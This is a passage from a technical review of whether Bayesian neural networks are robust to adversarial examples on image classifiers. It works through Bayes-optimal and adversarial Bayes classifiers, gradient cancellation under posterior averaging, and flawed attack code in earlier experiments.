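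The worked example suggests why a smaller slope may not help. If we divide every weight by 100, the attack moves the log-odds of a typical input from class +1 from 0.28 to −0.128, and its probability of class +1 from 0.57 to 0.47. The general bound is now informative, since it limits the change in probability to about 0.10. But dividing the weights doesn't change any predicted label, so accuracy under attack is still 4.4%. The loss on a typical attacked input does fall, from 12.8 to 0.76, because the classifier is less confident.

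Blaas and Roberts also suggest that a smaller prior variance may shrink the margin between the top two classes along with the slope. They treat the mostly steady fall in loss as evidence against this explanation. That evidence is weak, because the rescaled example shows that shrinking margins can themselves lower the loss. As they acknowledge, the study is also limited because attacks give only upper estimates of robust accuracy and the posteriors were approximate.

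A prior could instead push the weights of the weak features towards zero, which would protect the classifier while data are scarce. With more data, the likelihood would overcome any prior that gives some probability to weights near the true ones. About 1,000 examples would cancel even prior odds of 10²⁶ to one in favour of the robust setting. A prior can keep the robust setting permanently only by excluding the true weights, which would make the model incorrect.

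A smooth prior is accurate and helpful if the true relation between inputs and classes is stable. Whether it is stable depends on the data distribution.

### When the optimal classifier is robust

With a correct model and unlimited data, the posterior predictive generally gives the same label as the Bayes classifier. *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples* (Richardson and Weiss, 2020) derives conditions under which the Bayes classifier is robust or vulnerable, for two equally likely classes and perturbations measured by l2 distance.

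Their simplest positive result concerns two Gaussian classes that have the same variance σ² in every direction. If σ is much smaller than the distance between the class means, then for almost all points the Bayes classifier is robust to any perturbation smaller than half that distance. The worked example has this form, with class means 2 × √(2² + 1,000 × 0.1²) = 7.48 apart, so the bound is 3.74. The successful attack is consistent with this result because shifting all 1,001 features by 0.2 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of 6.3. Against l2 perturbations of size 2, the same classifier would keep an accuracy of 95.9%. A claim that exact inference is or is not robust therefore has to specify the perturbation distance.

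A second positive result uses a model closer to real images. Each class is a mixture of Gaussians, and each Gaussian spreads along a flat, low-dimensional surface, with a little noise of standard deviation σ around it. All the Gaussians must have the same σ and must extend along their surfaces by the same amounts in their main directions, which means that the matrices describing this spread have the same singular values. As σ approaches zero, the Bayes classifier becomes robust, for almost all points, to any perturbation smaller than half the shortest distance between surfaces of different classes. The proof also assumes that each point clearly belongs to one Gaussian within its class and that a perturbation of this size does not change which one.

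Vulnerability arises when the classes have very different spreads. Suppose both classes are Gaussian, and the variance of class 1 in some direction shrinks to zero while class 2 keeps some variance in every direction. Almost every point of class 1 then comes arbitrarily close to the boundary of the Bayes classifier. Richardson and Weiss extend this to mixtures in which every Gaussian in one class has a counterpart in the other that meets the same condition. These results do not depend on the number of dimensions.

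As a one-dimensional example, let classes 1 and 2 both have mean 0, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1 respectively. Near zero the density of class 1 is far higher, but it falls off so quickly that the two densities are equal at ±0.030. The Bayes classifier assigns inputs between these points to class 1 and all others to class 2, and it is right 98.7% of the time. But every input it correctly assigns to class 1 lies within about 0.03 of the boundary.

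To test the theory on realistic images, Richardson and Weiss fitted mixtures of this kind to photographs of faces and to handwritten digits, then sampled new images from the fitted mixtures. Because they knew the distribution exactly, they could compute the Bayes classifier, whose accuracy was close to 100% on all 15 datasets. In one version of the data, all the Gaussians had the same small noise, and in another, each class also had an outlying Gaussian with much larger noise. When the task was to tell male from female faces, the average l2 perturbation needed to fool the Bayes classifier was 3.3 in the first version and 0.9 in the second. Perturbations of about 3 visibly changed the faces, while those below 1.5 were almost invisible.

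Richardson and Weiss then trained convolutional networks, the standard type for images, on the datasets with equal noise. On all 15, the networks were accurate but far easier to fool than the Bayes classifier. For smiling versus unsmiling faces, the average perturbation needed to fool the network was 0.86, compared with 3.14 for the Bayes classifier. Training on up to a million examples did not help. Fooling a support vector machine with a radial kernel, an older method that separates the classes by a wide margin, took a perturbation of 2.23 after training on the same images. They conclude that adversarial examples are often an avoidable fault of the learning method.

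The datasets with equal noise give the strongest support for the hope that Bayesian inference provides robustness. On these datasets, exact inference with the correct model would give a robust classifier, and a trained network's vulnerability would be due to how it learned. However, Richardson and Weiss stress that a classifier built from the true distribution can be arbitrarily vulnerable if the classes differ enough in spread. They did not test Bayesian neural networks, so their study does not show whether averaging over a network's posterior would recover the robust solution where one exists.

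Tsipras and colleagues prove that some problems have no classifier that is both highly accurate and robust. In their version of the strong-and-weak problem, the strong feature equals y with probability p, which is at least one half, and −y otherwise. The weak features are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and variance 1. For an adversary who can shift every feature by at least 2η, any classifier with a natural accuracy of at least 1 − δ satisfies

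robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

If p is 0.95, a classifier that is right on 99% of natural inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

The proof uses a single attack, which shifts every weak feature by 2η against the true class and leaves the strong feature unchanged. The shifted weak features look exactly like those of the opposite class, so an attacked input with a correct strong feature is indistinguishable from a natural input of the opposite class with a misleading one. Let a be the classifier's error rate on natural inputs with a correct strong feature, and b its error rate on those with a misleading one. Its natural error is pa + (1 − p)b, which is at most δ. Because the attack swaps the two groups and reverses the correct answer, the classifier's accuracy under attack is pb + (1 − p)a. Given the limit on natural error, this accuracy can't exceed δ · p / (1 − p).

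The theorem covers every classifier, including the Bayes classifier, and Tsipras and colleagues note that the conflict remains even with infinite data. Whether photographs behave like this is less certain. When the same researchers trained a linear classifier on MNIST in the ordinary way, it gave weight even to pixels only weakly related to the label, as the theory predicts. But Richardson and Weiss found that their support vector machines were also harder to fool than convolutional networks on real photographs, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by an average of 7 percentage points.

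### The adversarial Bayes classifier

Frank (2024) explains in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that the adversarial Bayes classifier minimises the adversarial error, which is one minus the robust accuracy, whereas the Bayes classifier minimises the ordinary error. The two classifiers therefore generally differ.

We can find the Bayes classifier by choosing the more probable class at each input separately. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, explain that this method fails for adversarial error because the error at one input depends on the labels the classifier gives to all points around it. The best label for a point therefore depends on its neighbours' labels. They prove that a classifier minimising adversarial error still exists under general conditions. The posterior predictive gives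 class probabilities for each input separately, and choosing the most probable class minimises only the ordinary error.

In one dimension, the difference shows up in the position of the boundary. Let p₁ and p₀ be the densities of the two classes, and let a be a point where the region assigned to class 1 begins. Frank gives the conditions for continuous densities:

Bayes classifier: p₁(a) = p₀(a)

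adversarial Bayes classifier: p₁(a + ε) = p₀(a − ε)

The second condition compares the inputs on either side of the boundary that an adversary could only just push across it. In the example with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, a radius of 0.05 moves the boundary from ±0.030 to ±0.080. The Bayes classifier has a natural accuracy of 98.7%, but its robust accuracy is 46.8% because every class 1 input is open to attack. The adversarial Bayes classifier has a natural accuracy of 96.8% and a robust accuracy of 94.7%.

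Frank found that in many one-dimensional examples the two boundaries lie within ε of each other. Even so, shifting the boundary by 0.05 doubles the robust accuracy in this case, because almost all of class 1 lies in such a narrow band.

For the problem with 1,001 features, the classifier that uses only the strong feature is an adversarial Bayes classifier. An adversary can shift every weak feature by 0.1 towards zero and the strong feature by 0.2. The weak features then have mean 0 in both classes and carry no information, while the strong feature has mean 1.8y. No classifier can exceed an accuracy of Φ(1.8) = 96.4% on these inputs, and the strong feature alone achieves this against the worst attack. This argument is an instance of a general theorem that Frank uses, by which the lowest possible adversarial error equals the highest Bayes error that an adversary can create by moving the inputs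 of each class by at most ε.

Overlap between shifted classes also limits the robust accuracy that any training method can achieve. Zhang and Sun (2024) estimated this limit for standard image datasets in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*. For CIFAR-10, they put the ceiling on certified accuracy at 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best existing method in 2023. The ceiling depends on estimates of how the classes overlap, which nobody knows exactly for photographs. Frank cites a robust accuracy of 71% on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 8/255. Testing with attacks can overestimate robustness, but this figure is still a reason for caution about the ceiling.

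### How much data robustness needs

Even when the true distribution allows a robust classifier, finding it can take more data than ordinary accuracy requires. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ in d dimensions and variance σ² in every direction. If θ has length √d and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), a single training example is enough, with high probability, to achieve an ordinary error of at most 1%. Achieving a robust error of at most 1% against l∞ perturbations of size up to ε, where ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, is possible with a number of examples proportional to ε²√d.

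"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" proves a lower bound on robust error that applies to every learning algorithm, including exact Bayesian inference with the correct prior and likelihood. The data come from two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, with means θ and −θ and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. θ is drawn from a standard Gaussian prior, and σ is a constant times d^(1/4). With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, the expected error under ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is almost as bad as guessing.

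The proof uses the exact posterior. After n examples, the posterior for θ is Gaussian with mean m. A new input from class +1 is Gaussian around m, and one from class −1 is Gaussian around −m with the same spread. If no entry of m is larger than ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from every input of class +1 and add it to every input of class −1. The two classes then have the same distribution, so any classifier is right only half the time.

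Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5 and ε is 1. If θ were known, a linear classifier would have robust accuracy above 99.9%. After one training example, exact inference classifies more than 99.9% of natural inputs correctly, but by the theorem, the expected robust error of any algorithm is at least 49.8%. With a second example, this bound falls below 5%. The number of examples required grows roughly as √d, so the need for extra data becomes serious only in very high dimensions.

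The amount of training data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second problem in which every feature is either +1 or −1. An adversary with a radius below 1 can't change a feature's sign, so rounding each feature to +1 or −1 undoes the attack, and one training example is again enough. They suggest that this is why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on attacked images fitted them fully but correctly classified only 47% of attacked test images, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones.

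More data may not remove every disadvantage of robust training. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) cites a proof that a larger training set can widen the generalisation gap between robust and standard models. But the extra data need not have labels. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. The stability part measures whether predictions change under perturbation, which requires no labels. The paper shows that with enough unlabelled inputs, learning a robust classifier can be almost as easy as learning an ordinary one. The standard likelihood has no stability term and contains one factor for each labelled example, so adding unlabelled inputs would leave the standard posterior unchanged.

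## The argument that averaging over the posterior cancels the attack

In the example with 1,001 features, every feature carried some information about the class. Photographs may instead leave many directions of input space unused, and the data do not determine the weights in those directions. Some networks in the posterior will then respond to a change along an unused direction one way and others the opposite way, so their average may not respond at all.

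This is the strongest theoretical argument that Bayesian averaging provides robustness by itself. Carbone, Wicker and colleagues published it in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020). The same six researchers proved a sharper version in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025). Feng and colleagues call the theory correct but reject the experiments published with it.

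### Gradients that point off the data manifold

The argument assumes that natural inputs lie on a data manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. For example, suppose inputs have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and every natural input has x₂ = 0. The manifold is then a line in a plane, and an adversary can move an input along the line or off it.

Suppose a network has zero loss everywhere on the manifold. Moving along the manifold leaves the loss at zero, so the gradient of the loss has no component in that direction. Any gradient that an attack could follow must therefore be perpendicular to the manifold. If natural inputs filled the whole space around a point, no such direction would exist. Bortolussi and colleagues conclude that a perfectly fitted network can be vulnerable to gradient-based attacks only where the manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space.

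Wherever a smooth, nonnegative loss equals zero, it is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero in every direction, including off the manifold. The argument therefore makes more sense if the loss is tiny but positive, rather than zero as it assumes. With two classes, let p be the probability of the true class and z its log-odds, or logit. The gradient of the log loss is −(1 − p) times the gradient of z. As p approaches 1, this factor shrinks the gradient without changing its direction, and FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's components. We can therefore study the gradient of the logit instead. The 2025 theorems also concern the gradient of the model's output.

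A single trained network can have large gradients off the manifold. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. A linear subspace is a flat surface through the origin, such as the horizontal axis in the example. When all the training inputs lie in one, gradient descent changes each neuron's first-layer weights only by combinations of those inputs. The part of the weights that points off the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value. If d is the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number of directions off the subspace, and k of the m neurons are active, then with high probability the gradient off the subspace has a length of at least

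√(kℓ / 2md)

If half the neurons are active and half the directions are off the subspace, this bound is 0.35, regardless of how long training lasts. Melamed and colleagues also give conditions under which one small shift off the subspace changes the predicted labels of many inputs. Such a shift does not bring an input closer to natural inputs of the other class, so the new label is an error.

### How opposite gradients cancel

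Let h(x₁) be the correct logit on the horizontal axis, and consider two functions:

f₊(x) = h(x₁) + 3x₂

f₋(x) = h(x₁) − 3x₂

They agree on every natural input because x₂ is zero there, but their slopes in x₂ are 3 and −3. Their average is h(x₁), which does not depend on x₂.

Bortolussi and colleagues prove that infinitely wide networks always allow such a pair. A smooth function on a manifold can be extended to the surrounding space with any chosen slope off the manifold at a given point. Wide enough networks can approximate any smooth function and its gradient together, so some weight settings come arbitrarily close to each of the two extensions.

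For the slopes to cancel, the posterior must also give both members of the pair equal probability. Carbone and colleagues argue that it does if the prior is uniform or very wide, because networks that agree on the whole manifold have the same likelihood. But if the prior favours f₊ by three to one, so does the posterior, and the average slope is 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. Even a uniform prior over weights may favour one function, because more weight settings may produce it. The cancellation requires the settings with opposite gradients to have equal total probability, and the 2025 paper therefore describes it as a conjecture in the earlier work.

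The 2025 paper proves the conjecture for a GP whose data lie in a linear subspace. The posterior mean of a GP at an input x is a weighted sum of kernel values:

m(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The weights αᵢ depend on the training data but not on x. Let v be a direction at right angles to the subspace, so that v · xᵢ = 0 for every training input. If the kernel is a function g of the dot product x · xᵢ, its slope in direction v is

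g′(x · xᵢ) · (v · xᵢ) = 0

If the kernel is instead a function of the squared distance between x and xᵢ, its slope is

2g′(‖x − xᵢ‖²) · v · (x − xᵢ) = 0

because x and xᵢ both lie in the subspace. Every term in the sum has zero slope, so m(x) does too. This is true for any number of training examples and any labels. In classification, the αᵢ have no simple formula, but the posterior mean is still a sum of this form and the same proof applies.

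The result carries over to neural networks because a BNN with independent Gaussian priors approaches a GP as its hidden layers become infinitely wide. The kernel of a fully connected network depends on x · x, x · xᵢ and xᵢ · xᵢ. Moving x in direction v changes the first two at rates 2v · x and v · xᵢ, which are both zero. The authors claim this guarantee only for infinitely wide networks.

For fully connected networks, however, a symmetry argument gives the same cancellation at any width. Reversing the part of each neuron's first-layer weights that is perpendicular to the subspace leaves the likelihood unchanged, because the training inputs have no component in those directions. It also leaves the prior density unchanged if the first-layer weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean zero and equal variances. Every network therefore has a partner with equal posterior density, which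 responds to a perpendicular shift δ from a point x on the subspace exactly as the original responds to −δ. This makes the posterior predictive the same at x + δ and x − δ, so its slope at x in those directions is zero wherever it is smooth. The argument still requires an exact posterior, a prior centred on zero and directions in which the data never vary.

Some GPs stay protected far from the starting point. With the common kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2λ²), a shift of length t perpendicular to the subspace multiplies every kernel value, and so the posterior mean, by exp(−t² / 2λ²). The mean moves towards zero but never changes sign. With a kernel that depends only on the dot product, the mean doesn't change.

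### A model with 700 unused directions

For example, suppose a linear classifier of 784-pixel images is trained on images that are always zero in 700 directions of the input space. The likelihood does not depend on the weights for these directions, so those weights keep their prior, which we take to be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the data have fixed the other 84 weights, and that every classifier sampled from the posterior gives a particular image a logit of 4 for its true class, or a probability of 0.982.

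An adversary shifts the image by an l2 distance of 0.5 within the 700 directions. If u is the vector of unknown weights and δ is the shift, the logit becomes 4 + u · δ. Because u has mean zero, the average logit stays at 4. The average probability falls only slightly, to 0.980, because u · δ has a standard deviation of 0.5. Even a shift of 10 lowers it to about 0.65. The logits are symmetric around 4, so the average probability stays above one half, and no shift in these directions changes the label.

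A single sampled classifier is far more vulnerable. Its vector u has a length of about √700 ≈ 26.5, so a shift of 0.5 directly against u moves the logit by about 13.2, from 4 to −9.2. Bortolussi and colleagues note that the variance of the off-manifold gradient generally does not vanish, so the robustness holds only in expectation.

In practice, a BNN averages over a finite number of samples, S. An adversary who knows the samples can attack their average weight vector, whose length is about √(700 / S). With ten samples, the length is about 8.4, so shifting the input by 0.5 can move the averaged logit by about 4.2. This takes the logit from 4 to about −0.2 and changes the label.

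If the defender then draws ten fresh samples, the shift is no longer aligned with their average. It moves the averaged logit up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.16.

| Samples averaged | Change in averaged logit, samples known to the adversary | Typical change with fresh samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.42 | 0.016 |

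Finite sampling can therefore explain a failure only if the failure mostly disappears when the defender draws new samples. Bekasov and Murray (2018) ran this test in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*. They used two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, as Gilmer's group had, with 1,000 training points and a logistic regression on the squared coordinates. The attack searched the surface of a sphere for the point where a 1,000-member ensemble gave the highest probability of the wrong class. Bekasov and Murray then recomputed that probability with a new ensemble of the same size, trained or sampled in the same way.

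| Method | Wrong-class probability, attacked ensemble | Same points, new ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate posterior sampling | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Variational inference | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Bootstrap | 0.961 | 0.957 |

With the single most probable setting of the weights, the model gave the wrong class a probability of 0.999, so averaging over an accurate posterior helped a great deal. Drawing new samples from that posterior also undid most of the remaining attack. New samples made little difference with variational inference, so most of its failure was due to something other than finite sampling. The bootstrap, which retrains the model on random resamples of the data, gave almost no protection.

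Bortolussi and colleagues say the bootstrap fails because resampling makes models differ along the data manifold rather than off it. That does not directly explain this result, because the attack never left the spheres. The experiment also shows why zero loss on the whole manifold is a demanding assumption. The most probable setting had an error rate below one in 100,000 on random test points, yet with only 1,000 training points there were still confident errors on the manifold. Averaging random weights for off-manifold directions can't remove those errors.

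### Nearly empty directions

Most directions in real image data have little variation rather than none. Melamed and colleagues measured this with principal component analysis, which orders directions by how much the data vary along them. On MNIST, 86 of the 784 directions account for 90% of the variance, and 153 account for 95%. The remaining 5% lies in the other 631 directions, though some of these have no variance at all because the corner pixels are black in every digit. On CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%.

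With many examples, even slight variation can determine a weight. Take a linear regression in which the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, the noise has variance 1 and the prior on the weight is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. With 60,000 examples, the posterior mean of the weight is

60,000 × 0.01² / (1 + 60,000 × 0.01²) = 6/7

of the value that fits the data best. If the slight variation is correlated with the label, the posterior mean is not zero, and averaging preserves it.

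A small posterior mean in each direction is enough for an attack. If each of the 700 weights has a posterior mean of 0.3, the average weight vector has length 0.3 × √700 = 7.9, so a shift of 0.5 moves the averaged logit by 4.0. This is almost as much as the attack on ten known samples achieved, but neither exact averaging nor fresh samples can undo it. The 1,001-feature classifier failed for the same reason. A prior with a mean of 0.3 would have the same effect even if the directions were completely empty.

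The manifold may also be curved. The GP proof uses one vector v at right angles to all the training inputs, which is possible only if they lie in a flat surface. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved manifolds when only nearby training points influence a prediction, because a smooth surface is nearly flat over short distances. Their reasoning is plausible for a single gently curved surface, but it fails if the other class is nearby in the off-manifold direction.

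For example, suppose two classes lie on parallel lines 0.3 apart, and we fit a GP to one training point on each line, directly opposite each other, with values 1 and −1. With the exponential kernel above and λ = 1, the posterior mean has a slope of −6.5 at the first point, towards the second, so the gradient does not vanish. The mean reaches zero halfway between the lines, at 0.15, and the change of label there is correct.

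### A zero gradient at one point

A zero gradient at an image says little about the rest of the region open to the adversary. Suppose that the averaged logit at a distance t off the manifold is

4 − 100t²

Suppose the logit is 4 − 100t² at distance t from the original image. Its slope is −200t, which is zero at the image, but the logit still falls to 0 at t = 0.2, and beyond that the predicted label is wrong. A gradient attack fails if it starts exactly at the image, but starting 0.05 away gives it a slope of −10 to follow. The zero gradient is therefore an example of gradient masking rather than robustness.

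The symmetry of the prior does not rule this case out. Suppose every function under a GP prior is a random multiple of 1 − 25‖x‖², and we observe the value 4 at the origin. The kernel satisfies the conditions for cancellation, and the posterior mean is 4 − 100‖x‖².

That prior is contrived, and more realistic ones can give much more protection. One example is the GP that corresponds to an infinitely wide neural network with one hidden layer, no constant terms, and ReLU activations, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If this GP is fitted to the values 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = −2 on a line, the posterior mean at the second point keeps its sign until the input has moved about 9 off the line. The extent of the protection depends on the kernel and the data, and the theorem gives no radius for it.

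There is also a mismatch between the gradient in the theory and the one that an adversary would use. Carbone's group define the attack by averaging the loss gradients of the sampled networks, but a BNN classifies with the averaged probability. If network s gives the true class probability pₛ, the gradient of the loss of the average is

Σₛ (pₛ / Σᵣ pᵣ) · ∇(−log pₛ)

Networks that still favour the true class get more weight in this sum. On the manifold, where all the networks agree, the two gradients are equal. Off the manifold they can point in different directions, so if one cancels, the other may not. Feng and colleagues note that averaging the loss gradients generally gives the weaker attack.

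Bortolussi and colleagues state that their theorems guarantee protection only against gradient-based attacks. Carbone and colleagues add that there is no rigorous way to test how close a trained network is to the theoretical limit, and that their result does not guarantee that Bayesian neural networks trained on finite data are safe.

### Random weights in a nonlinear network

Random weights with mean zero cancel at every distance in the linear classifier, but they don't always cancel in a nonlinear network. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives an input of 1 from the image's position on the manifold, plus tξ from a shift of length t off the manifold, where ξ is a normally distributed random weight with mean 0 and variance 1. The neuron's average output is 1 when t = 0, 1.08 when t = 1 and 1.76 when t = 3. The average rises because ReLU sets negative values to zero but keeps positive ones. It rises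 by the same amount for a shift in the opposite direction, so the slope at t = 0 is still zero, as the symmetry requires.

In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) studied Bayesian averaging under covariate shift, a change in the distribution of inputs between training and use, such as added noise or fog. They proved that, for fully connected networks with independent Gaussian priors, if the training inputs never vary in some direction, the first-layer weights for that direction keep their prior distribution. The averaged prediction of a ReLU network then depends on how far a test input has moved in that direction. For example, the corner pixels are black in every MNIST training image. If noise brightens them at test time, the network multiplies them by weights drawn from the prior.

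The usual alternative to averaging is the single most probable setting of the weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. A zero-mean Gaussian prior peaks at zero, so MAP sets the undetermined weights to zero and those pixels don't affect the output. In the model with 700 unused directions, the MAP logit would therefore stay at 4 after any shift in those directions, without sampling. Melamed and colleagues similarly found that smaller initial weights, or a penalty on the squared weights, can make a single network more robust off the data subspace.

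Experiments by Izmailov and colleagues are consistent with this analysis. When they sampled BNN posteriors with HMC, the weights for the lowest-variance directions of MNIST followed the prior almost exactly. Noise added to the 50 lowest-variance directions hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected MAP, while noise in the 50 highest-variance directions affected both about equally. On CIFAR-10, a larger network sampled with HMC was over five percentage points more accurate than MAP on ordinary test images, but on the most strongly pixelated images it was 44% accurate, compared with 69% for MAP.

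These results show that averaging over undetermined weights can do more harm than setting those weights to zero. They leave open how a BNN would perform under a small-radius attack, because the corruptions were much larger than typical adversarial perturbations and nobody chose them to cause errors on particular images.

As a remedy, Izmailov's group propose a prior that gives first-layer weights less variance in directions where the training inputs vary less. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, I the identity matrix, and α and ε positive constants, with ε small, the prior is

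N(0, αΣ + εI)

In a direction with no variation, the prior variance is ε. If ε were 0.01 in the 700-direction example, the attack on ten known samples would move the logit by 0.42 instead of 4.2. This prior improved accuracy under many of the corruptions, although the Bayesian average still did worse than MAP when the contrast of CIFAR-10 images changed. The prior doesn't help in directions where slight variation has given the weights a non-zero mean, because the mean causes the problem there rather than the variance.

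### Conditions for having no adversarial examples

The cancellation argument relies on the posterior average staying the same as an input moves off the data manifold. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) relies on uncertainty instead, and counts an input as adversarial only if the model classifies it confidently. Such an input either lies far from the training data or is a small perturbation of a confidently classified input that the model confidently assigns to another class. If "confident" means a probability above 0.9, a cat image whose probability of "cat" falls to 0.46 does not count as adversarial, although it would count as an error in robust accuracy.

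Their theorem has two conditions. The model must predict the correct label with certainty for every training input and for every transformed copy that has the same label under the data distribution, such as a shifted or rotated image. This lets the model classify new inputs correctly as well as the training inputs. On the two spheres, for example, a model whose predictions don't change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere to classify both spheres correctly.

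The other condition concerns inputs far from this extended training set. Because the model's output is continuous, each point in the set has a ball around it in which the prediction stays confident. Outside all the balls, the epistemic uncertainty must exceed a threshold. Gal and Smith measure it by the mutual information between the parameters and the label, which is how much we would expect to learn about the parameters from seeing the label. For a confidence level of 0.9, the threshold is the entropy of a 90–10 prediction:

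−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325

The proof has two cases. Inside a ball, the model confidently gives the same label as at the centre. Outside the balls, the mutual information exceeds 0.325, and the entropy of the prediction is at least as large. The probability of each class must then lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so the prediction is not confident. For example, if seven out of ten sampled networks are certain of "cat" and three are certain of "dog", the average probability of "cat" is 0.7 and the mutual information is 0.611, well above 0.325.

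The theorem does not specify the size of the balls or the distance between them. If the balls of two classes are very close, a small change can move an input across the narrow uncertain gap between them, and the model's prediction goes from a confident "cat" to a confident "dog". If the balls are very small, the model is uncertain about almost every new input that is not a transformed copy of a training input. An adversary could then make the model abstain by changing the input slightly.

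Gal and Smith stress that they have not proved that a model satisfying these conditions exists. They also note that, depending on the kernel, a GP's uncertainty may rise too slowly away from the data or not rise at all. Checking the uncertainty condition would require bounding the uncertainty at every input outside the balls. This is a worst-case search over a high-dimensional space, much like the search for adversarial examples that the theorem was meant to make unnecessary.

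The condition on transformations is no easier to check. Gal and Smith acknowledge that it is very difficult to say which transformations leave the labels of real data unchanged, and Carbone and colleagues make the same objection. On the spheres, the relevant symmetry is obvious. Bekasov and Murray already knew that the correct boundary was a sphere, so they tried a prior that favours nearly spherical boundaries by drawing the coefficients of the squared coordinates towards a common value. With this prior, the highest wrong-class probability fell from 0.558 to 0.341, while the average confidence in the correct class on ordinary test points rose from 0.976 to 1.000.

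## What attacks on trained Bayesian neural networks found

The theorems on gradient cancellation assume infinitely wide networks and an exact posterior, so they do not establish how a trained BNN behaves under attack. Researchers have tested real networks for two claims, that the averaged prediction keeps the correct label and that uncertainty rises when the label changes, which would let a system refuse to answer. Early experiments supported both claims, but Feng and colleagues traced much of that support to programming errors. In their own attacks, BNNs failed about as completely as ordinary networks.

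### Early evidence of robustness

The clearest sign of cancellation comes from a toy problem in which the data manifold is known. Bortolussi and colleagues placed their inputs on a diagonal line in a plane and fitted networks with one hidden layer to a smooth function along that line. With 512 neurons and HMC, the averaged prediction had an average slope of 0.013 at right angles to the line, compared with 0.123 for a single network trained by gradient descent. With 16 neurons, the slopes were 0.056 for HMC and 0.434 for gradient descent. When the model assumed less noise in the data, cancellation was weaker, and the HMC slope for 512 neurons rose to 0.048.

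Carbone and colleagues looked for the same effect in image classifiers. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the averaged loss gradient shrank as they included more posterior samples and settled near zero at about 100 samples. They attacked 500 test images at an l∞ radius of 0.1, computing each gradient from 250 samples. For comparison, they added or subtracted 0.1 at random from every pixel. The table gives the percentage of images that the networks still classified correctly.

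| Network | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, VI | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VI | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

Random noise lowered accuracy more than PGD did in three of the four rows. Carbone's group took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished, so the attacks could not use them. The randomly altered images also lie within the radius, so the HMC network's robust accuracy on MNIST could not have been higher than 85.0%. The figure under PGD was 97.0% because the attack failed to find misclassified images that exist within the radius.

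The later paper by Bortolussi and colleagues gives lower figures, for networks with a single hidden layer of 512 neurons. Under PGD at a radius of 0.1 on MNIST, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 86.4% with HMC, from 97.4% to 50.8% with VI, and from 98.4% to 33.4% for a single network. On Fashion-MNIST at a radius of 0.05, accuracy after the attack was 63.9% with HMC, 58.1% with VI and 41.0% for the single network. The paper also compares more than 1,000 networks under FGSM. The more accurate HMC networks were also more stable, whereas the most accurate single networks tended to be less stable. The radius differed between training methods, so this comparison does not show which method was the most robust.

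Attacks that don't use gradients are a useful check on gradient masking. Yuan, Wicker and Laurenti (2020), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks*, found that such attacks can beat gradient-based ones on BNNs, especially when the approximation to the posterior is more accurate. We would expect this if a more accurate approximation hid the gradient without removing the errors. Bortolussi and colleagues used ZOO, an attack that queries the network and estimates slopes from small differences in its output. It was much less effective against BNNs than against single networks, and least effective against BNNs trained with HMC. This result is the best remaining evidence for the robustness claim, but it is not decisive, because estimated slopes are also uninformative if a small change to the input leaves the computed output exactly the same.

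The main favourable result on detection came from Lewis Smith and Yarin Gal in 2018, the same year as their theorem on idealised models. They used a large network that classifies images of cats and dogs, and approximated the posterior with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random set of neurons for each prediction and treats the resulting networks as posterior samples. According to Feng and colleagues, Smith and Gal ran ten steps of PGD at a radius of 10/255 and reported that epistemic uncertainty could help detect the attacked images.

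### Errors in the attack code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind these results and found that the attack in the code from Carbone's group applied the softmax twice. A BNN averages probabilities, so its output has already been through a softmax, but standard attack software is written for raw scores and applies another. With ten classes, a prediction of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest then becomes 0.23 for the correct digit and 0.085 for each of the others. The loss that the attack is meant to raise therefore always lies between 1.46 and 2.46, whereas the real log loss has no upper limit.

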